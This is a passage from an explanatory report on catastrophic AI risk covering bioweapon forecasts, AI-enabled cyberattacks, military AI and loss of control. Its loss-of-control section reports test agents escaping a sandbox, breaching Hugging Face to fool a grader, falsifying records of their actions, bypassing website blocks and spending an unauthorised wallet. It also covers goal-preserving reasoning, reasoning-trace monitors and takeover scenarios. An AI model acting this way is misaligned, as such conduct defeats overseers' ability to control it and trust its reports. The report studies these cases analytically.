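Such tools are spreading quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The count alone is weak evidence of danger, because most biological tools have nothing to do with pathogens. Experts consulted for a spring 2026 review by NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described recent progress as continued refinement rather than fundamental change.

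A state also may not need a new virus, since it could try to use an existing one. How much danger AI design adds therefore depends on whether an engineered pathogen would be worse than a natural one, which Jetelina lists as one of the field's unanswered questions.

### Forecasts of epidemic risk

Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk from the whole pathway. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

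After o3 had reached that level, the institute asked a different group of 77 forecasters about the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median was again 0.3%, so the first group's 1.5% is not a reliable estimate of the current risk. The second group may not have known about o3's result, or they may have thought a test score mattered less than the first group had expected. Either way, people's estimates of what they would believe if AI reached a milestone are an unreliable guide to what they believe once it has.

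Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the 77 forecasters also predicted the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it would finish the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, at 16% and 8%. The people with the most relevant laboratory experience therefore expected novices to do far better than they did, which counts against the claim that experts exaggerate how difficult the work is.

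Of the 65 respondents who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. These forecasts cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks carried out with or without AI, so they are not estimates of AI-caused epidemics.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a future trial found higher success rates among novices with AI:

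| Novices with AI who finish the core tasks | Median outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A tenfold rise in novices' success therefore raises the risk only about fourfold. The three points lie close to a straight line, and extending that line to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2%. On this rough reading, the forecasters attribute most of today's risk to causes that don't depend on novices' skill, such as accidents and state programmes. But novices would account for most of the risk if half of them could do the work.

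GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models the novice pathway separately. It assumes that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a pathogen of a certain complexity, and that it also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

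The 2025 trial's results don't quite rule out a ten-percentage-point gain. The upper end of the margin of error for the core tasks is a success rate of about 17%, which is 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%. However, the exercise differed from making a dangerous pathogen, and the GovAI model's starting figure of 0.15% is a judgment, since no lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic.

Forecasters think preventive measures could reduce the risk. In the institute's first study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also strengthened their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These measures act at the knowledge and materials stages, before laboratory skill matters.

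The novice pathway is now specified well enough to model, with experimental evidence for the knowledge stage and a first test of production. Most of the disagreement is about production, especially whether AI can guide an inexperienced person through work that goes wrong in ways they don't recognise. The expert pathway is much less complete. The public evidence for it is mainly about the capabilities of design tools and about suspicious requests, and little connects either to a finished weapon. The forecasts for both pathways concern epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, whereas a tenth of humanity is about 8,000 times that number.

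## Cyberattacks and autonomous weapons: pathways through deliberate use and error

Criminals and state hackers already use AI to break into computer systems, including those of companies that run essential services. There is much less evidence that AI-assisted attacks could cost $100 billion or kill many people. Armies already use AI to guide weapons. The catastrophes people fear from military AI could happen in several ways, one of which doesn't require an autonomous weapon (a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action).

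### What attackers have done with AI

Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025, and about $893 million of that, or about 4%, came from complaints linked to AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). SecureWorld calls the AI figure a minimum, which seems right, because victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them. The 22,364 AI-linked complaints averaged about $40,000 each, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Fraudsters may use AI mainly on richer victims, though, so AI itself may not explain the whole difference.

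Most of the $21 billion comes from deception. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, attributes $8.6 billion to investment fraud, $3 billion to fraudulent business emails and $2.1 billion to fake technical support, together about two-thirds of the total. The category "data breach" accounts for only $435 million. The best-known statistic on cybercrime is therefore a poor guide to attacks on infrastructure such as power stations.

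Evidence about computer break-ins comes mainly from governments and technology companies. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency has responded to attacks on federal and local government and on critical infrastructure, in which the attackers used tools with AI agents that automate stages of an intrusion. The agency says such tools increase the speed and scale of attacks, but it won't say how many federal agencies the attacks have affected.

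Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and victims are less likely to notice failed attacks. Breaching an operator does not necessarily stop its service, since an intruder may get no further than the email system.

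States use AI at several points in their hacking operations. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Chinese and North Korean hackers who use it to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers have also found evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure.

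### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model to secure their own software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that such abilities would soon spread to people who might not use them safely.

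Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and separated two abilities an attacker needs: finding a software flaw, and exploiting it to make the software do something it shouldn't. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so the trend would have reached the same level around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

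The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

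The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details. Epoch AI's review partly supports him on finding flaws, but an attacker also has to exploit them, and Mythos did bring a jump in that ability.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at simulated attacks with many steps. It completed one simulated attack in full in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. However, the simulated networks were vulnerable, and the institute couldn't determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

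### The case for the defence

The same ability also helps software owners, who can repair a flaw if they find it first, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June.

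Finding a flaw protects users only once it is fixed, and Schneier complained that almost none of these flaws had been. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws now limits progress. If users install a patch 20 days after its release, and attackers need 30 days from the release to work out how to exploit the flaw, the users are protected in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the users are exposed for 18 days. Epoch AI expects that wide access to abilities like those of Mythos would force people to install patches much faster.

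Large companies can probably adapt to that more easily than a rural water system. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that many small and medium-sized firms can't get adequate security resources and that AI will probably widen the gap. The national security practitioners had the same worry about small utilities. AI could therefore reduce the average number of successful attacks while leaving some essential services more exposed.

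Some defences work even when a flaw remains. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI recommends automatic containment of intrusions and human approval of payments. (ARTEX is an AI tool that attackers have used.) Automatic containment matters because a person may respond too slowly to an automated attack.

### From costly crime to catastrophe

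| Question | Answer for a catastrophic cyberattack | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what starts the harm? | Criminals or states | Observed for smaller attacks |
| What does AI add? | Speed, more attempts and better exploitation of flaws | Observed for speed and scale, shown in experiments for exploitation |
| What steps lie between? | A break-in, control of important systems, failure across many of them and slow recovery | Observed separately, assumed in combination at this size |
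| What could stop it? | Repairs, containment, backups, manual operation and fear of retaliation | Observed for smaller attacks, judged by experts for larger ones |
| How does the harm reach catastrophic size? | Many essential services fail together and stay down | Mostly modelled or assumed |

Chin's flowchart runs from a capable model to an attack and then to damaged infrastructure, disrupted supply chains or international conflict. Chin cites Stuxnet as a precedent, a program discovered in 2010 that reportedly disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Stuxnet shows that code can destroy machinery, but the damage was at a single site.

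GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused. A 2015 attack in Ukraine left about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours. That is at most 56,000 customer-days, compared with 700 million person-days in GovAI's scenario.

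GovAI found no single technical bottleneck to a $100 billion cyberattack. The main obstacle is organisational, because attackers must coordinate many kinds of skill against dozens or hundreds of targets. A few states may already be able to do this, but they have strong reasons not to outside a war because they fear retaliation. An AI system that let unskilled attackers do it would probably be more dangerous in other ways. GovAI therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly safeguards, and suggests that a $10 billion attack, which looks much easier, may be a more useful threshold.

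In an older scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, hackers have already overcome the difficulties GovAI describes. They cut power to 93 million Americans, at a cost of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal. Deaths also rise as health and safety systems fail. The scenario helps insurers prepare for a blackout, but the size of the loss is not evidence that anyone could cause one.

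Computer worms avoid the coordination problem because they copy themselves from machine to machine. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm did about $1 billion of damage and the NotPetya worm about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions could have done about $100 billion. The main obstacle to building such a worm is that it needs a rare and very powerful kind of exploit, which is much harder to make than the rest of the worm. The 2017 attackers didn't have to make one because they used leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency.

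Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit within three months, and that anyone could download the AI without safeguards. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, all before Mythos arrived. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call these dates conservative.

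The broadest attempt to quantify these risks is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It models nine scenarios, from email fraud to espionage, and estimates the expected damage in each by multiplying four factors, from the number of attackers to the damage per attack. Because the factors are multiplied, an AI that raised each by half would make the expected damage about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in email fraud.

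They call the numbers illustrative, with good reason. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For all the others, the estimates came from a language model simulating five invented experts. In the ransomware scenario, which has both kinds of estimate, the human experts' increases were far larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large. AI has also improved since the study. One of the study's hypothetical future levels is an AI that solves every task in two benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview essentially does so on one of them.

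Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars. Their two infrastructure scenarios each concern a single facility, so their models leave out failures that spread from one service to another. Such failures don't require an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. AI had no known part in it, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had this kind of accident in mind when it put AI-introduced errors in infrastructure among the most likely causes of a major harm.

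The speed of recovery matters as much as the number of failures. In GovAI's scenario, restoring power after one day instead of seven would cut the disruption to a seventh. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* argues that the US government's handling of smaller incidents already shows weak coordination between agencies and a lack of central leadership.

Small cyberattacks are well documented because they are so common. Victims file complaints, investigators study the traces, and researchers can test AI on simulated networks. These methods don't work for a catastrophe that has never happened and that depends on links between systems, many of which the systems' owners keep secret or don't know about. The best-supported pathway to $100 billion in damage is the accumulation of ordinary crimes, which is not what people who fear a catastrophic cyberattack usually have in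 mind. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that the harm comes from many scattered incidents, and that the EU's rules may cover AI that multiplies them.

### Three pathways for military AI

Chin covers autonomous weapons in a single sentence, which says that people or AI systems could misuse them to cause mass casualties. At least three pathways fit under the heading of military AI:

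| Question | Cheap mass attack | Faster escalation | False nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what starts the harm? | A state or armed group | An incident between rival states | A faulty signal or analysis |
| What does AI add? | Weapons that need few operators | Reactions too fast for commanders to review | Errors that leaders may trust too readily |
| What steps lie between? | Production, delivery and the selection of victims | A response, a counter-response and a wider war | Leaders believe the warning and retaliate |
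| What could stop it? | Air defences and limits on supply | Human approval and contact between governments | Independent sensors, time and doubt |
| How does the harm reach catastrophic size? | Very large numbers of weapons | War between major powers | Nuclear weapons |

#### Cheap mass attacks

Armies have used AI-guided weapons for years. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though the panel didn't establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch after a person has picked the target, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this guidance raises the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

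The main obstacle to a small group killing on a massive scale with these drones is the number it would need. If half of the drones in an attack got through and each killed one person, killing a million people would take two million drones. Ukraine says it made about that many in 2024, so an industrial state could build enough, but a terrorist cell could not. A small group could still kill hundreds or thousands, which would meet California's definition of a catastrophe but not the Delphi study's death threshold.

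Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they can spare civilians. A more accurate weapon needs fewer shots. Hitting one target takes about seven drones at a 15% hit rate and one or two at 75%, so fewer go astray. A machine also doesn't fire out of fear, anger or exhaustion. US policy requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is meant to keep people responsible for what they order.

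But accuracy helps only if someone has chosen the right target. In 2024, intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine *+972* that they had often spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom an AI system had marked as a militant in Gaza. Israel's military disputed the account and said analysts verify targets independently. Formal human approval may not mean much if the person giving it has neither the time nor the information to disagree. In the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' report, Philip Reiner and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, warn that military algorithms fail where data is dirtiest, testing falls short and the stakes are highest.

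#### Faster escalation

Researchers have studied escalation by letting language models play countries in simulated crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models and found that all of them tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them.

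These games are weak evidence about real wars. The models respond to a written scenario with no lives at stake, and a crisis designed around nuclear threats encourages nuclear responses. Human players sometimes escalate in war games too. When Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in the same game, the models and experts broadly agreed but differed on particular choices, and the models' behaviour changed with their instructions. The studies are a good reason not to rely on a language model's advice in a crisis, but they can't show how often leaders would follow it.

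Automated systems have already reacted to one another in financial markets. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, which Chin uses as a precedent for gradual loss of control, trading programs helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares, and prices rebounded within half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel some trades. A government can't undo the sinking of a ship by its automated defences, so it would have to slow the interaction between opposing systems before either side fired.

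#### False nuclear warnings

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' foreword, policy keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but AI is entering the systems that detect attacks, issue warnings and help leaders decide. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under such a rule, a leader makes the final decision but could still base it on a false alarm.

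In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. Better AI could make such errors rarer, but an alarm could still be much more likely to be false than real. Suppose a real attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on a given day, and the system always detects one but also gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. About 1% of alarms would then be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that share would rise only to about 9%. Officers who have seen fewer mistakes may also be less ready to doubt the next alarm.

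The evidence for the final step of this pathway is stronger than it is for cyberattacks, because existing nuclear weapons could kill millions of people, but the evidence for the earlier steps is weaker. It is unknown how often AI would produce a convincing error and whether people would catch it, and governments keep most of the relevant information secret. For mass drone attacks, as for cyberattacks, the evidence on small-scale attacks is much better than the case for a catastrophe.

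#### International talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. The convention's expert group had a mandate to prepare elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty.

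The treaty talks cover weapons that select and attack targets. A treaty could limit cheap mass attacks and require human judgement before a strike, which might also slow escalation. It would do little about a false nuclear warning, because software that only advises a leader isn't a weapon and would fall outside the treaty.

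## Loss of control: what has been observed and what is inferred

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI began stopping them on the day it noticed. A catastrophic loss of control would require AI systems to keep what they had taken while people tried hard to get it back, and no known system has done that.

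### The argument in four steps

The standard argument for this danger has four steps:

1. Developers build agents that plan and act better than people in most areas.
2. The agents' goals differ from what the developers intended.
3. The agents gain resources or resist correction, because this helps them reach their goals.
4. People can't recover control.

The second step comes from how developers train AI. They reward an agent for good results rather than writing goals into it directly, and the agent may learn to pursue whatever earned the reward. Similarly, if a school pays teachers for exam results, they may alter answer sheets instead of teaching better.

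The third step relies on instrumental convergence. An agent that books flights and one that proves theorems have different goals, but both can do more with extra computing power, and neither can finish its work if switched off. Both therefore have a reason to gather resources and stay on, even without malice or fear of death. Chin pairs this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make it kind.

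Instrumental convergence describes what would help an agent, which isn't always what the agent will do. An agent that plans only an hour ahead gains little from hoarding computers, and one that has learned to value correction has a reason to accept being switched off. Field describes two outlooks among researchers, who see AI as either a "tool" or an "agent". The two groups disagree about whether an AI will do what would help it.

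| Question | Answer for loss of control | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what starts the harm? | Capable agents whose goals differ from their developer's intentions | Observed for today's agents; experts disagree about stronger ones |
| What does AI add? | The AI systems themselves carry out the harm | Observed in small incidents |
| What steps lie between? | Agents gain access and resources, hide what they do and survive attempts to stop them | Observed for access and some concealment, assumed for surviving a determined shutdown |
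| What could stop it? | Monitoring, limited access, better training and switching the agents off | Observed for today's agents; experts disagree about stronger ones |
| How does the harm reach catastrophic size? | AI systems control enough of the physical world to kill people or keep them from power | Assumed |

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put numbers on a similar chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated each of these probabilities on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

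| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such agents | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some agents seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. Treating the first two steps as now certain would raise this to about 10%, and Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can make agents safe and whether people could contain agents that seek power.

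### What AI agents did in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a hacking test in which each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. They found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research network. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents worked together and 700 of them took part in the attack. They left more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board in less than a week.

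The agents were trying to pass the test. Most had already found the answers by cheating, but they expected an automated grader to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that grader. The grader did not check this, so the work did not raise their scores.

Even this trivial goal led them to seek a kind of power. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered information and access that might be useful to the group, much as instrumental convergence predicts. Other agents read the messages and refused to join in, one because the activity was "clearly unethical". The same model produced both agents that attacked and agents that declined, so it is hard to attribute a single fixed intention to it.

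The agents were also persistent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In early July, OpenAI's security team wiped an earlier board without realising how the agents were using it, and within days the agents had built another.

Developers want some of this persistence. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses another internal model, which OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, but it also behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and restored it after adding safeguards. People could still correct this model, but the persistence that caused the unwanted behaviour also made it useful.

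Cotra hadn't expected to find agents trying to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained a false entry. The agents meant to deceive the grader, but people would read the same records. The investigators found fairly obvious false entries but couldn't rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

Many of OpenAI's usual safeguards were not running during the test. The company later found that its normal product setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure. It also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had improved them using what it learned from the incident, so they might do less well against something new. The monitors rely on the reasoning that models write down as they work, and OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer model,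 Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face was one of several cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. One agent repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical, then got past a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". Both agents seem to have known that they might be breaking a rule, but they were trying to finish a task, and neither case is evidence of a plan beyond that task.

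Forlini doesn't name the government website, so it is unclear whether it is the Australian Medicare data portal that an OpenAI agent breached in June. The Australian government learned of that breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called its direct effects minor. The delay matters more to the loss-of-control argument than the damage, because people can't stop an agent before they know what it is doing.

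Anthropic disclosed similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The report shows that OpenAI isn't the only company with this problem, but describes nothing on the scale of the July attack.

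The safety lab Apollo Research observed behavior that comes closer to resisting correction. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) reports that this Chinese model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that a model with bad goals could reason in the same way. This is direct evidence that a model can think about preserving its goals, but it would be much harder for a model to preserve them while developers are looking for such attempts.

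METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which grades 44 cases from before the July attack, is the most relevant evidence for the last step of the argument. In 25 of the cases, agents both overstepped their limits and deceived someone, and in five they took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. METR judged that surviving a high-priority effort to shut them down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities. METR relied mostly on public reports, so it may have missed worse cases.

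Developers can fix some of the causes of these incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and impossible tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. But researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Both views can be right, because a company can correct last summer's mistakes and still make new ones, which a more capable agent would find faster.

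### From a break-in to a takeover

Cotra wrote that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her scenario for the rest of the way, agents secretly set up a lasting operation inside an AI company, bring newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the systems that might detect it. The company hands more and more of its work to these models. Governments and armies come to depend on them too, and the agents can then seize power by force.

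She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, by early 2027. Her 50% is a judgement about how far the agents' behaviour had changed since the simpler cheating of early 2026, and it can't be read as a probability. Most of the remaining steps have no precedent, and several depend on people continuing to hand over work without noticing a problem.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is much more specific. In this scenario, a fictional American company automates its AI research during 2027. Its staff find evidence that their best model is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using the model, which designs a successor loyal to itself. Governments let AI run much of the economy and the armed forces,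 and robots build new factories. In 2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down and control stays with humans, but only a small group of them.

The dates make the scenario easy to check, but they are also its weakest part. Its writers' median dates were somewhat later, and titotal argued in a 2025 critique that their forecasting model assumed a growth curve with little evidence behind it. The order of events may be more useful. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading companies, and agents there have cheated and deceived, as the scenario's early chapters describe. These similarities don't test the later chapters, in which the AI still needs people to build robots and give it control of weapons. Governments could refuse to do either, which is easy to miss in a general warning about superintelligence.

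### Predicting the outcome without the route

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is a mistake to ask for such a route. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, it will kill everyone. They include a story about how this could happen but don't offer it as a forecast. They point out that one can predict that a beginner will lose to the best chess program without knowing a single move. Anyone who could predict all the program's moves would play as well as it does.

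Chess ratings can predict a result without predicting the moves. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1% (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(800/400)) = 1/101). But those ratings are calculated from a long record of games. There is no such record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, so confidence about who would win needs some other basis.

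Chess players also start with equal pieces. A beginner with enough extra pieces can beat any program, and humanity would start with nearly all the power stations, factories and soldiers. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that skill can make up for a large handicap, since programs that started without a knight have beaten grandmasters in fast games. People are also giving up some of this advantage as they connect AI to more systems. A harder difference to dismiss is that a chess program knows all the rules and can practise against itself millions of times. An AI trying to invent a weapon or take over a country would have to learn much of what it needed from slow experiments in the real world.

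The chess analogy, even if perfect, would support only the last of the argument's four steps. A chess program tries to win because its programmers built it to, but the dispute about AI is largely over whether it would act against people at all. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that it would, by comparing training with evolution. Evolution shaped people to eat nutritious food, but it produced a taste for sweetness that artificial sweeteners satisfy without any nutrition. The agents of 2026 are some evidence for this part of their case, because they pursued test scores in ways their developers never wanted.

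A danger can therefore be credible without a stated route if there is good evidence of the opponent's strength and of the conflict. Doctors knew that smoking caused lung cancer long before they could explain how, because they had counted the deaths, but nobody can do that for superintelligence. The missing route is a reason to be less certain than the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies, though not to dismiss the danger. It also makes it harder to know what would help. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid that problem by asking governments to stop anyone from building such a system, which would block every route.

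### RAND's attempt to find a route to extinction

In 2025, three researchers at RAND looked for a way in which AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether AI could cause extinction and set aside whether it would try.

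Vermeer's team thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive because humanity is numerous and widely spread. The team found a pandemic more plausible. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought engineered diseases could probably come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

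The third possibility was climate change. Ordinary warming would leave some habitable places, but an AI that secretly organised the production of far more powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team therefore couldn't rule extinction out. It did conclude that none of these scenarios could happen by accident, and that an AI would need four things to succeed:

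- a goal that involves human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people

The agents of 2026 concealed some of their actions, but there is no sign that they met the other requirements. The last requirement may be the hardest to meet, because AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. Advanced robots would reduce that dependence, which is why the factories in *AI 2027* matter so much to its plot.

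Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object that three people can't list everything a superintelligence might think of. This is fair, but some limits, such as the number of warheads that exist, apply to any mind. The study also set a stricter test than the loss-of-control argument requires. An AI that left everyone alive but could never be removed from power would not meet RAND's test for extinction but would still be an existential catastrophe. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits, but he favours research on AI safety and better defences against pandemics.

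### The case for ordinary controls

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton describe AI as an important technology like electricity or the internet, rather than a separate, superintelligent species. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from product development and adoption, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can kill people.

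They also think the usual argument confuses intelligence with power, since a very capable AI can still have little power if people limit what it can reach. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important decisions before a company let it make important ones, and that dangerous flaws would probably show up at that earlier stage. They prefer controls that engineers already use for other technology, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and access limited to what a task requires, and don't rely on giving AI the right goals. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether it is real, and they favour measures that would also help against other dangers. Kapoor's signature on the June 2026 letter about DNA screening fits this approach.

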